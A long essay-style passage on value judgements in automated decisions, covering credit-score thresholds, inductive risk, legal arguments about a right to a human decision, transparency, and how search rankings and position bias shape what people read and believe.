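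A bank can estimate the interest it loses on a refused customer and the money it loses on a default, but it can't work out from its accounts whose losses to include. If the applicant is a good payer, she also loses something when she is refused, perhaps a flat or a business. If the bank took this into account by raising *R* from 1 to 2 and left *D* at 9, the threshold would be 2/11, or about 0.18, and she would get the loan. One could also argue for raising *D*, because an unaffordable loan hurts the borrower too.

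The formula also assumes that the bank cares about average cost. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) instead sets thresholds to limit losses in the worst cases, and studies insurance contracts that would require a firm to use the resulting threshold. Under such a contract, an insurer would influence whether our applicant gets her loan.

The ratio of costs can enter the system earlier, through the error measure used in training. Counting each default five times and refusing above 0.5 gives the same result as counting it once and refusing above 0.167. The applicant's score is 0.43 with the weighting and 0.13 without it, and each is below the corresponding threshold. A committee that reviewed only the threshold would see a neutral-looking 0.5 and might not notice that someone had judged one error to be worse than the other.

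A fairness constraint limits how far the system's results may differ between groups. Suppose that, among applicants who would repay, the bank refuses tenants twice as often as homeowners, and it decides that the two rates should match. It might raise the tenants' threshold to 0.14 and lower the homeowners' to 0.08. Our applicant would then get the loan if she rents her home but not if she owns it. The bank could instead require only that a given score correspond to the same risk of default in both groups. If the scores already meet that requirement, it can keep the threshold at 0.10 for everyone and refuse her whether she rents or owns.

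A system generally can't meet every standard of fairness at once. This is one reason for the long dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. According to Susienka, COMPAS wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often than White people. The program's owner rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka notes that much depends on which conception of fairness one uses.

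### The argument from inductive risk

Long before banks used machine learning, philosophers argued about whether scientists could avoid choices like where to set the threshold. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that they could not. Rudner found the usual arguments for this view weak. One was that scientists need values to choose which problem to study, but an opponent can reply that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner therefore wanted to find values in the scientific procedure itself.

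1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

His example for the fourth premise compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that may be faulty. People would demand much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis was later called inductive risk.

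The argument also covers conclusions that nobody acts on immediately, because deciding what a test of a model has proved involves weighing one error against another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to a contest in which research teams tried to predict how people's lives would turn out, mostly without much success. If readers wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to make their policies more effective. If readers wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may spend money on algorithms that harm the people they are meant to help.

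Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed the first premise. He imagined a scientist who has tested a batch of polio vaccine and must decide whether to accept that it contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would suit both. Jeffrey suggested that scientists should instead report the hypothesis's probability, and that the doctor and the vet should each use it to decide whether to give the vaccine.

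Credit scoring already divides the labour this way. The agency reports a 0.13 probability of default and each bank applies its own threshold, so the agency doesn't have to judge how bad a default is. Jeffrey's reply works for the threshold, although it only moves the value judgement to the bank.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He said that reporting a probability of 0.13 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.13, so the same question arises about whether the evidence for that number is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. A credit agency faces the problem in practice, because it has to give the bank a number and decide that its model is good enough to sell. It could report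 a range, say from 0.08 to 0.19, but then someone must choose how confident to be that the range contains the right answer.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion partly by appealing to the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. For example, if a credit agency reports grades from A to E, someone has to decide where C ends and D begins. A bank that lends only to applicants graded C or better has let the agency set its threshold.

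Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same risk in earlier stages of research, before there is any probability to report. In one of her cases, a 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. Experts evaluated the same rat liver slides in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and got different results each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 evaluation couldn't agree, so they decided by majority vote.

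A pathologist who classifies borderline growths as harmless risks underprotecting the public, while one who classifies them as cancer risks burdening industry with unnecessary rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would help, because a general leaning in either direction would then affect all the groups alike, but here other liver damage revealed the higher doses. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 evaluation.

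A regulator who received only a final estimate of the cancer risk could not undo the pathologists' judgements that went into it. For the same reason, Jeffrey's reply does not address most of the value choices in the bank's pipeline. The bank can choose what to do when the estimate is 0.13, but the agency has already decided what counts as a default, whose records to use, which features to include, how to weigh errors and which of several equally good models to keep. Someone also chose to predict default rather than ask what loan the applicant could manage. The bank chooses the fairness constraint if it is applied through the thresholds, and the agency chooses it if it is applied during training.

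If the agency published all these choices alongside the score, a careful bank could allow for some of them. But a bank that cares only about debts that are never repaid can't calculate their probability from a score that predicts whether borrowers will fall ninety days behind. It would need the agency's records or a new model.

### Software defaults and models built by AI

People often make these choices without deliberating. Douglas observes that scientists usually take their standard for a statistically significant result from the tradition of their field or from a statistics package. Machine-learning packages also have default settings, and a common one is to sort cases at a probability of 0.5. By the formula above, 0.5 is the right threshold only if *R* equals *D*. A bank that kept it would be treating refusing a good payer as exactly as bad as lending to a defaulter. Our applicant would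 get her loan, and so would someone with a 45% chance of defaulting. The bank would probably notice its losses soon, but it might never notice less visible default settings, such as how a program handles a file with a blank field.

A person wrote each default setting, but not for this bank, and the analyst who left it unchanged may not know it exists. In that case, nobody has compared the two errors in the lending decision, although the software weights them equally. This is consistent with Rudner's argument, because he said he was analysing what accepting a hypothesis requires, not what scientists think when they do it. He thought it dangerous to make value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", but still counted them as value decisions. The bank could have changed the setting, which is a good reason to hold it responsible for the result, whether or not that also makes the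 refusal a human decision.

Sometimes a person thinks about a choice and makes it without having the authority to do so. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes programmers who have to turn an ambiguous policy into code. They settle the ambiguity themselves and in effect take over the power to define the policy.

AI systems can now do much of this work. A manager could give an AI agent the file of past borrowers and ask for a credit model. The agent might decide what counts as default, drop the incomplete records, pick the features and set the threshold before anyone looked at its code.

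An agent's choices affect applicants in the same way as a person's. If it defines default as ninety days behind because most of the examples it learned from do so, it repeats a convention that other people adopted for their own purposes. If it is instructed to reduce the bank's losses, it may calculate *R* and *D* correctly but leave out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. People influenced both choices through the examples and the instructions, but perhaps nobody compared the alternatives. A manager who reviews the finished model could still compare them if the agent's report mentions them. Reporting only the model's accuracy wouldn't be enough. The hospital program predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients, and the problem was that someone had chosen to predict cost.

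## Whether choices made in advance make the outcome a human decision

If people choose what a model predicts, which records it learns from and where the threshold lies, perhaps they also make every decision that follows. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asks whether the law should give people a right to have a person decide. He has to address the possibility that a person always decides already, because the right would then add nothing.

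Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, gives three reasons for thinking that no decision is wholly automated. First, designers choose the kind of model. For a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, they also choose the number of layers and how to connect them. Second, people select and clean the training data, write the labels, and adjust the model when its results are poor. Third, people maintain the running system, for example by moderating its output or repairing its data centre.

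These contributions don't all affect the outcome in the same way. A designer who leaves out job tenure changes who gets a loan, but an electrician who repairs the data centre doesn't, because the system needs power whether it grants or refuses the loan. Huq noted that an engineer still had to guide parts of a 2017 Google project to build software that designs other models. AI agents can now do more of the design work than software could when he was writing.

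Huq concludes that a right to human involvement of any kind, at any time, would give people nothing they lack. He therefore takes the demand for a human decision to be about the timing and quality of that involvement. Someone who asks for a human decision wants a person to consider her case after the software has classified her, and an engineer who set the system up years ago is "cold comfort". Huq reads Article 22 of the GDPR the same way, but points out that the regulation doesn't settle what the later involvement must consist of. A reviewer might reconsider the whole case on its merits or only check that the system ran properly.

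He compares this with the difference between rules and standards in law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, is defined before anyone drives, whereas a court decides what a standard such as "drive reasonably" means afterwards, when it considers what a particular driver did. Demanding a human decision is like demanding a standard, because in both cases the grounds for the outcome are settled after the event.

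The comparison explains why people want a decision made after the event better than it explains why they want a person to make it. A judge who applies the 50 limit is a person looking at the case afterwards, but has almost nothing to weigh. A language model can assess afterwards whether someone drove reasonably, even if nobody has listed in advance which factors count. The credit model fits neither category well. Its content is fixed in advance, like that of a rule, but our applicant can't read it and so can't plan by it, and being able to plan is much of what drivers gain from a posted speed limit.

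### From choosing a rule to deciding a case

Huq doesn't claim that designers decide each case. Someone who wanted to claim it would need an argument like this:

1. People chose the label, the data, the model and the threshold.
2. Those choices, together with the facts in the applicant's file, settled the outcome.
3. Whoever makes the choices that settle an outcome has decided it.
4. So people decided to refuse this applicant.

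Suppose the bank's software sends the refusal without a loan officer. The first two premises are then true, apart from any random numbers used in training. The third premise is the problem, because it implies that the applicant helped to decide on her own refusal. She chose to stay in her job for nine years, to use 60% of her credit limit and to apply to this bank, and those choices also helped to settle the outcome.

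Even if the premise is limited to people who make the rules, it has a likely counterexample. Suppose a legislature sets a sentence of exactly five years for a crime, and a judge convicts a defendant and imposes it. The legislators settled the length of the sentence as firmly as the agency and the bank settled the refusal, but they had never heard of the defendant, and most people would say that the judge sentenced him.

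American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. Huq cites two Supreme Court cases about property owners in Denver. In *Londoner* (1908), the city had charged individual owners for paving a street, and the Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), a state board had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%, and the Court held that the owners had no such right. The increase may have cost some owners more than the paving did, but it came from a general choice rather than a judgement about any one of them.

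The earlier account of deciding as a mental act explains why choosing how to score people differs from deciding a particular case. A person must consider a question before they can settle it for reasons. The agency's staff considered how to score people whose files look a certain way, but never whether the bank should lend to this woman. Answering the general question doesn't amount to answering each particular one, because someone who looks at a particular case may find something in it that changes their mind about the general answer.

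This reply works less well for a programmed speed limit. If asked beforehand about a driver doing 71 in a 60 zone, the councillors would have said at once that she should be fined. They expected such cases and approved the result, so it is natural to say that they decided and the camera carried out their decision. The driver taking a child to hospital is a harder case. If the councillors discussed emergencies and refused to make an exception, they more or less decided her case too. If they never considered emergencies, the camera is applying their words to a situation they had no view on.

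The designers of the credit model couldn't have answered such a question even about an ordinary applicant. Before training, nobody at the agency knew whether someone with our applicant's file would score above 0.10, and they trained the model to find out. Similarly, a programmer whose chess program beats her with a move she would never have found didn't choose that move, even though she wrote the program.

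Choices made in advance are a strong reason to hold people responsible for an outcome, but a weaker reason to say that they decided it. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without having decided that the dog should bite anyone. The agency and the bank can likewise be responsible for a refusal because they built and used a system that they knew would refuse people.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, exclude upstream work, such as coding, product design and the human part of training, from their definition of a human in the loop. They require that a machine first sort the cases and that a person then have some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones. That influence can be procedural, such as moving a case up the queue, or it can extend to reversing the result. They don't regard upstream work as unimportant, but they are studying how a person's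 presence, real or merely apparent, affects the people whose cases are being decided, and they observe that including designers makes it hard to draw useful distinctions. This reason depends on their purpose, and someone investigating who is to blame for a bad system might reasonably define the term more broadly.

### How much of the rule people understood and approved

How well designers can foresee outcomes depends on what they automate. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes between coding an existing rule, imitating people's past judgements, and learning a new rule from outcomes.

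When a welfare office turns its published policy into code, it starts with a rule that officials have discussed and approved clause by clause. If the code follows that rule faithfully, a refusal is close to being the officials' own decision. But the officials approved the policy, and the code may do something different. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years on the basis of flawed software, although nobody had approved a policy of treating software faults as missing money.

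A school that trains a model on marked essays starts with thousands of marks that teachers were presumably willing to defend individually, but no teacher wrote down the rule behind them. Programmers once tried to code experts' reasoning directly in programs called expert systems, and failed partly because people can't always explain how they reason. A model can be trained on examples without such an explanation, but it may arrive at similar marks in a different way. If it gives high marks for sophisticated vocabulary, it will agree with the teachers much of the time, because good writers tend to use such words. It will also give high marks to an elegantly worded essay that makes no sense. Most of the teachers would reject this rule if they saw it, even though they approved the marks used to train the model.

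When a model learns from outcomes, people approve the target, but the search for accuracy largely determines how much each fact counts. A lender can still study the finished rule before using it. In our small formula, one missed payment cancels out eight years of steady employment. If a committee noticed this, debated whether it was acceptable, and then adopted the formula, it would have approved the rule much as it would approve a written policy.

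With hundreds of facts that affect each other's weight, a committee can't do this. It can only approve the rule under some description, such as "whatever best predicts default", which can cover rules that people would find foolish. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an imaginary case where runners with bigger feet are faster, and the only sneaker supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue. A model would correctly learn that blue sneakers predict speed and pick the runners wearing them. This would meet the request of a coach who had asked for whatever predicts speed, but the coach might still be embarrassed to explain the choice to a fast runner with small feet.

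People don't always understand a rule better because they wrote it by hand. The chapter describes Johnson and Zhang's research on American housing authorities that gave veterans priority over the households struggling most with their rent. Helping those households seems closer to the basic purpose of housing assistance, and the authorities rarely stated their reasons. Using machine learning would have required them to agree on an explicit target. A learned rule can therefore have a clearer purpose than a handwritten one, even though its content is harder to follow.

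The claim that people decided the outcome is most convincing when a faithfully coded rule is applied to a case that the people who wrote it expected. It is least convincing for a large model that learned from outcomes and that nobody could have checked case by case. Even with the coded rule, nobody has judged the person's individual case.

### Accuracy and participation

Whether the lack of case-level judgement matters depends on what such judgement is good for. The answer also affects which rights the law should offer. According to *The right to human decision*, the main proposals are a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions entirely. The right to contest may be enough for someone who wants an error corrected, but someone who thinks no machine should sentence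 a defendant wants machines kept out of that decision entirely.

Huq argues that American courts judge accuracy by how a whole system performs, so a concern for accuracy doesn't necessarily require a person to look at each case. Courts accept that some convictions will be wrong even when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. He also argues that where people and models can both do a task, models often make fewer mistakes overall, and cites a study by Berk and colleagues of defendants arraigned for domestic violence. About 20% of those released under the existing practice reoffended, and the researchers estimated that relying on a model could have reduced this to 10%. A court can also lower that rate by releasing fewer people, so the figure needs to be read together with the number kept in jail.

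Adding a person can make results worse. From 2005 the Supreme Court allowed federal judges to depart from sentencing guidelines that had bound them. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq treats the guidelines as a simple algorithm and the judges' new freedom as human review. This is better evidence about consistency than about accuracy, because there is no list of correct sentences to compare the judges' choices with.

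That is also the best reply to the argument from accuracy. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, point out that there is a correct answer to whether someone committed a crime, but not necessarily to how long the sentence should be, which depends on what punishment is for. Even a prediction of reoffending is hard to check, since the sentence changes what the person does later. A model can also be more accurate than a caseworker and still not be accurate enough for its purpose, especially when a wrong prediction can lead to a child being taken from their parents. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses tools that screen for child abuse and says deployed models typically have an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8, which means that, given one case where the predicted outcome happened and one where it didn't, they rank the first as riskier 70% to 80% of the time.

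Participation might matter even when it doesn't improve the result, because people often feel they should be heard whether or not they win. Huq doubts that this requires a human listener. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge someone in a hurry, in public and perhaps out of dislike, and a machine could spare that person the experience. He suspects that wanting a human official may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which later generations may not share. He also rejects the hope of mercy as a basis for a right to a human decision, because mercy is by definition something nobody is entitled to.

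In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Coglianese supports Huq with examples from business. eBay offers buyers and sellers an automated way to settle disputes, and according to Coglianese, customers who need it are more likely to return than those who never have a dispute. But eBay's customers chose to trade there and can leave. A person whom the state refuses housing assistance cannot apply to another state instead, so her satisfaction or resignation is weaker evidence that the process treated her properly.

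Huq also compares the machine with a bad hearing, when the obvious remedy would be a better hearing. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, whom Huq quotes, offers a more fundamental reply. Allan holds that the law can claim a citizen's allegiance only if it treats her as an equal who shares moral responsibility for its demands, and that it does so by letting her take part. Huq doesn't find this compelling but admits that he can't fully answer it without a theory of what makes a state legitimate. If Allan is right, evidence about people's feelings can't settle the question, because a process they find pleasant could still fail to treat them as equals. Allan would also need to show that only another person can treat someone as an equal.

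### Giving reasons and receiving them

A hearing also lets people supply information. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq accepts that the case is troubling but thinks it misleads people about human review in general. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and everyone can ask an official to look again (the figures are invented). The official corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes but also grants 81 of the 900 claims the office had rightly refused. That leaves 40 wrongful refusals and 81 wrongful grants, so the total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 121. Huq calls the undeserving claimants Elizabeth Taylors.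 He thinks officials often can't distinguish them from the Catherine Taylors, and that wealthier or better-informed people will be more likely to appeal.

The total counts both kinds of mistake equally. If wrongly refusing someone is twice as bad as wrongly paying someone, the review reduces the harm from 200 to 161. In this example, the review is worth having whenever a wrongful refusal is more than 1.35 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Huq could answer that when the budget is fixed, every wrongful payment takes money from another family in need. The office then has to compare those harms, much as the bank's committee did when it chose a threshold.

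Huq also argues that new information often makes no legal difference. If the law is a closed rule, the people who wrote it have already decided which facts count. A driver who exceeded a speed limit of 50 is still liable even if the road was empty. If applicants keep mentioning relevant facts that a model doesn't use, Huq thinks the office should improve the model for everyone rather than correct cases one at a time.

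Both arguments work better against requests for exceptions than against requests to correct factual mistakes. Even under the strictest speed limit, it matters whether the driver was in the car. If the missed payment in our applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name, she is disputing a fact the formula already uses, not asking the bank to consider a new kind of fact. Retraining the formula won't correct her file. A person or system has to be able to receive the correction and judge whether it is true. Individual complaints can also reveal faults that affect many people, as Huq acknowledges. His arguments therefore leave a good case for a right to contest a decision, although they weaken the case for having a person reconsider everything from the beginning.

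People may also want the decision-maker to give them reasons. Huq replies that much government action comes without any. The US Supreme Court usually doesn't explain why it declines to hear a case, and trial judges often rule on objections without explanation. He adds that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system. This is true of the policy, and the agency can explain why it predicts default. But its only explanation for why a missed payment counts for 0.8 is that this number fitted the records best.

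Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an AI system that accurately predicted how a good judge would rule would be relying on correlations, such as patterns in the syntax of legal texts, and not on the kind of rationale that a valid ruling needs. If so, greater accuracy would not fix this problem. The argument applies to decisions whose validity depends on the grounds for them, such as most court judgments. It has less force for a speeding fine, because the ground for the fine is the measured speed, which is exactly what the camera uses.

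### A double standard of transparency

Huq doubts that machines are generally more opaque than people, which bears on how much explanation to demand from each. Nobody can observe another person's thinking, and scientists have no accepted theory of how the brain produces it. People can still make sense of each other's decisions because they are good at attributing beliefs and motives and can ask questions afterwards. Courts have elaborate rules for testing witnesses' testimony, just as specialists have tools for testing how models behave.

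Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. When an official explains a refusal, she gives her beliefs and aims, and nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of an algorithm's decisions should be similar, and shouldn't usually have to describe its internal workings.

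By this standard, the credit model does fairly well. Removing the missed payment lowers our applicant's predicted probability of default from 0.13 to about 0.06, which shows exactly how much the payment mattered. A loan officer who says the missed payment decided the matter may be sincere but mistaken, and nobody can check by having him decide again as if he had never seen it. But the applicant can ask the officer whether something outside the file would help, such as the fact that she was in hospital when she missed the payment. He can consider this and answer, whereas the model has no field for it.

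In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue instead that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. The essay marker shows one reason they could be right. If a teacher says that an essay is well argued, other people have a fair idea of what she noticed, because they read essays in roughly the same way. The same explanation of the model's mark would be false if the model had counted long words. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is reliable only if the system works enough like a person for those terms to fit, and checking that may require looking inside it. Scale is another reason, since a hidden fault in one widely used model can affect every case it handles.

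In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) thinks that the best arguments on both sides of the wider dispute fail because of normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, a problem that has little to do with opacity. According to an abstract of the article, the strongest current argument for preferring human judges is that judges owe people an explanation and only humans can give one. But Cox argues that normative uncertainty prevents human judges, too, from giving the kind of explanation people demand of machines. For example, a judge may be unsure whether a sentence should mainly deter others or give the offender what he deserves. If her written opinion relies on deterrence alone, it explains the sentence but not how she moved from doubt to that aim.

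### Being treated as an individual

Another reason to want case-level judgement is that a model scores people by what others like them have done. Our applicant's 0.13 comes from other borrowers' defaults, and she might reasonably object that she is a different person.

But people predict in the same way. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* follows the legal scholar Frederick Schauer in making this point about car insurance. A skilled driver of a red sports car may resent paying for other people's accidents. Her premium may fall if she lets the insurer install a device that records her driving. This treatment is less individual than it looks, because the insurer can interpret her record only by comparing it with other drivers' records and accidents. Similarly, when news of layoffs worries our loan officer, he is relying on what usually happens to people who lose their jobs. The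 driver can fairly ask the insurer to use more of the relevant facts about her.

Huq finds a more precise version of the complaint in a thought experiment by the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both have good evidence, but only the friend's depends on the colour of the screen at that moment, so only the friend would have noticed if it had been red.

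Huq thinks this matters when a decision punishes someone for a past act, because punishment deters people only if their conduct affects whether they are punished. It matters less for predictions, such as those used in bail or parole decisions, and governments mostly use machine learning for prediction. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest, so an individual can't base a right on it.

An individual does, however, have her own interest in being judged on evidence that depends on what she did. Suppose nine out of ten cars on a certain road exceed the limit, and the police fine every owner whose car used the road. A woman who drove slowly has a grievance even if the fines deter nobody, because the evidence against her would have been the same whatever she did. This doesn't show that she needs a human decision, since either a person or a machine can have evidence that depends on her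 conduct or lack it. A speed camera would meet her objection because it measures her own car, while an officer who fined her because most people speed there would not.

### What would make a decision better

Huq ends by suggesting that, where machines are suitable, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. Such a decision would come from a properly tested system with sound data and would respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review article presents the proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions by people or machines. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand machine decisions as a right in areas where machines have proved superior. As he did with Lai, he compares new systems with the officials they would replace, and points out that some claimants now wait years for an answer.

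The proposal depends on some agreement about what "better" means, and Solove and Matsumi argue that there is none for many decisions about people. A college may want to treat applicants consistently, assemble a varied class and make exceptions for unusual people, and these aims conflict. Machines give most weight to the aims that are easiest to measure. People can consider qualitative details that no database records, and emotion can help them notice what matters in a case. Solove and Matsumi also see some value in human inconsistency, because a bias that one system applies to everybody can do more harm than the scattered biases of many officials. They recognise that people design every system and that machines merely hide the human element, but they don't treat human design as a substitute for judgement in the particular case.

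Some of Solove and Matsumi's claims about machines have become harder to defend since 2024. A language model can take in an applicant's whole essay and discuss how to weigh hardship against grades, although it may do so badly and without feeling anything. They also describe human officials at their best, and a tired admissions officer with 800 files may notice very little. Still, Huq agrees with them that machines are not yet suitable for decisions with an ethical component, and he wrote that many questions in civil and criminal trials have one. He disagrees with them mostly about how many of the decisions that governments now automate have such a component.

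Cox's objection to the argument for better decisions applies even if machines become very capable. The Hercules of her title, whom an AI system may seem to resemble, is an ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. People who build a machine usually have to fix its objectives in advance, which Cox calls "dangerous if you are uncertain what he should do".

Suppose the bank's committee can't decide whether to count only the bank's losses, which gives a threshold of 0.10, or also what a refused applicant loses, which gives about 0.18. It leans slightly towards the lower figure and puts 0.10 into the software. The software then refuses everyone who scores between 0.10 and 0.18, including our applicant, as if the committee had been certain. The committee could program a compromise, say 0.14, under which she would get her loan. But it would still have to choose that number, and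 the software would apply it just as strictly to everyone.

Loan officers who shared the committee's doubt might lend to some of these applicants and refuse others. Their decisions would still reflect that doubt, but two people with identical files could get different answers, and the one refused would have good reason to complain. She could at least ask the officer to reconsider how much her own losses should count. If the software sends the refusals, she has to persuade the committee to reopen the question for everyone.

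## How search engines and recommender systems shape what a person decides on

A loan officer can only weigh what he has read. The officer in our example learned of the layoffs from a report that a search engine had picked out of perhaps thousands of pages mentioning the applicant's employer. If the search engine had ranked those pages differently, he might have read something else and stopped there.

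Search engines share much of their design with recommender systems, which choose and order items for a user by predicting how the user will respond. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, suggest products and choose which video plays next. They usually start from a record of what the user did before, rather than from a typed query as a search engine does.

### From candidates to an ordered list

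The software first gathers candidates. It can't examine billions of pages closely in the half second a user will wait, so a fast, rough method cuts them down to a few hundred or a few thousand. For the officer's search, the candidates might be pages containing the company's name. For a feed, they might be recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus popular posts from strangers.

A model then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate. It is trained much as the credit model was, but its labels are recorded responses, such as clicks, likes and replies, and new cases arrive every second. Search engines also use facts that have little to do with the user, such as how many other sites link to a page.

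Next, the system combines the predictions into a score, and someone has to decide how much each response counts. Suppose a platform gives one point for a like and ten for a reply. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34, so it ranks higher. If a reply counted for only one point, the scores would be 0.11 and 0.07, and the order would reverse. People reply to posts that infuriate them as well as to posts they enjoy, so giving replies ten points is a value judgement, like setting the bank's threshold.

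The system sorts the candidates by score, shows the top of the list and records what the user does with it. Developers later retrain the model on these records, using clicks as labels, so people's clicks affect how the system ranks later lists.

This process can affect a user in five ways. Inclusion shows someone an item they would not otherwise have come across. Order affects what people read first and whether they read an item at all. Omission happens when an item never becomes a candidate, or scores so low that nobody scrolls down to it. If a local newspaper reported that the employer was hiring at a second site, and the search engine left that article out, the officer would have no reason to suspect it existed. A summary replaces the items with the software's description of them. The slowest effect is a change in what the user wants. Someone who spends months with a feed may come to follow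 different people and care about different issues.

In practice, ranking a search result low is hard to distinguish from leaving it out. Hardly anyone looks as far as the fifth page, even though the results there are available to everyone.

### Position bias and retraining

People click more on items near the top of a list, partly because they often don't look at the rest. This is called position bias. In a simple model of it, a user clicks on an item if they look at its position and then find the item appealing enough to open.

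chance of a click = chance that the user examines the position × appeal of the item

Suppose the chance that a person looks at a search result is 1/rank, so everyone looks at the first result, half look at the second and one in five look at the fifth. If a thousand people made the officer's search, and 30% of those who looked at the report of layoffs clicked on it, the report would get about 300 clicks in first place and 60 in fifth.

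Real users don't follow 1/rank exactly. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) cite earlier research in which the share of people clicking fell from roughly 0.55 at the first rank to about 0.03 at the tenth. If the results were equally appealing, the 1/rank rule would predict 0.055 at the tenth rank. In their own experiment, where people had to spend at least two minutes on the results, the share levelled off at around 0.15 from the sixth rank down, which suggests that people look further down the list when they try harder.

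The model also assumes that an item is equally appealing wherever it appears. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, by the psychologist Robert Epstein and his co-workers, suggests that moving a page up the search results makes it more convincing as well as more visible. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result gives the right answer. People therefore learn to trust high-ranking results, and they may go on trusting them when they ask something with no single right answer, such as which brand of guitar is best.

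Position bias distorts rankings when developers retrain the system on clicks. Suppose the first four results in a list each have an appeal of 0.3, the fifth has an appeal of 0.55, and a result's click rate is its appeal divided by its position. From top to bottom, the click rates are 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.075 and 0.11. A model that learns from these rates without correcting for position will move the last result to third. Its click rate there is 0.18, higher than the 0.15 of the result above it, so the next retraining moves it to second. It then gets 0.275, still below the top result's 0.30, so it stays second despite having the most appeal.

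The second result stays in second place, although people who look at both results are nearly twice as likely to open it as the first. If it had started in first place, it would have got 0.55 and stayed there. The order therefore depends on where the items happened to start, and each new batch of clicks seems to confirm that order.

Engineers can correct for this by dividing each result's click rate by the chance that a user looks at it, which gives 0.275 / 0.5 = 0.55 for the second result and 0.30 for the first. To estimate that chance, they can shuffle the results for a small number of users and see how clicks change with position. The correction can't help an item that nobody has seen, because there is no click data to correct. To learn about such items, engineers have to show them to some users, a few of whom will get a worse list.

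Even a perfect correction would only recover how often people open an item after looking at it. An alarming headline about layoffs may score well on that measure even if the article is wrong.

### Experiments on biased rankings

It takes an experiment to show whether the order of a list changes what people think as well as what they click. Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known ones in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted their article in testimony to a US Senate committee. In the first four of five experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, two candidates in a past Australian election whom they knew little about. They said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine with five pages of results, and then answered again. The rankings favoured Gillard for one group, Abbott for another, and neither candidate for a control group.

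Epstein and Robertson named the result the search engine manipulation effect. Their main measure is the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the candidate favoured by the ranking they saw, which can make the effect sound larger than it is. In the fourth experiment, 1,400 of the 2,100 participants saw a biased ranking. Of those 1,400, 701 chose the favoured candidate before searching and 961 did afterwards. That is a 37.1% increase, but support within the group rose from 50% to 69%, or about 19 percentage points. This is still a large change for a search lasting about five minutes.

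The first three experiments gave increases of 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7%, but they had only 34 people in each group. In the first, nearly all the increase came from the group that saw the ranking favouring Gillard, where her votes rose from 8 to 22. In the group that saw the ranking favouring Abbott, his votes rose from 23 to 24.

The fifth experiment is closer to a real decision. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, before they had voted. The voters knew the three main candidates well, and the increase was 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson raise this to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people whose responses they call oppositional. But dropping people because they moved the wrong way would make almost any treatment look stronger, so 10.6% is the better estimate.

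Familiarity with the candidates probably explains some of the difference between the countries. In the large American experiment, the increase was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well.

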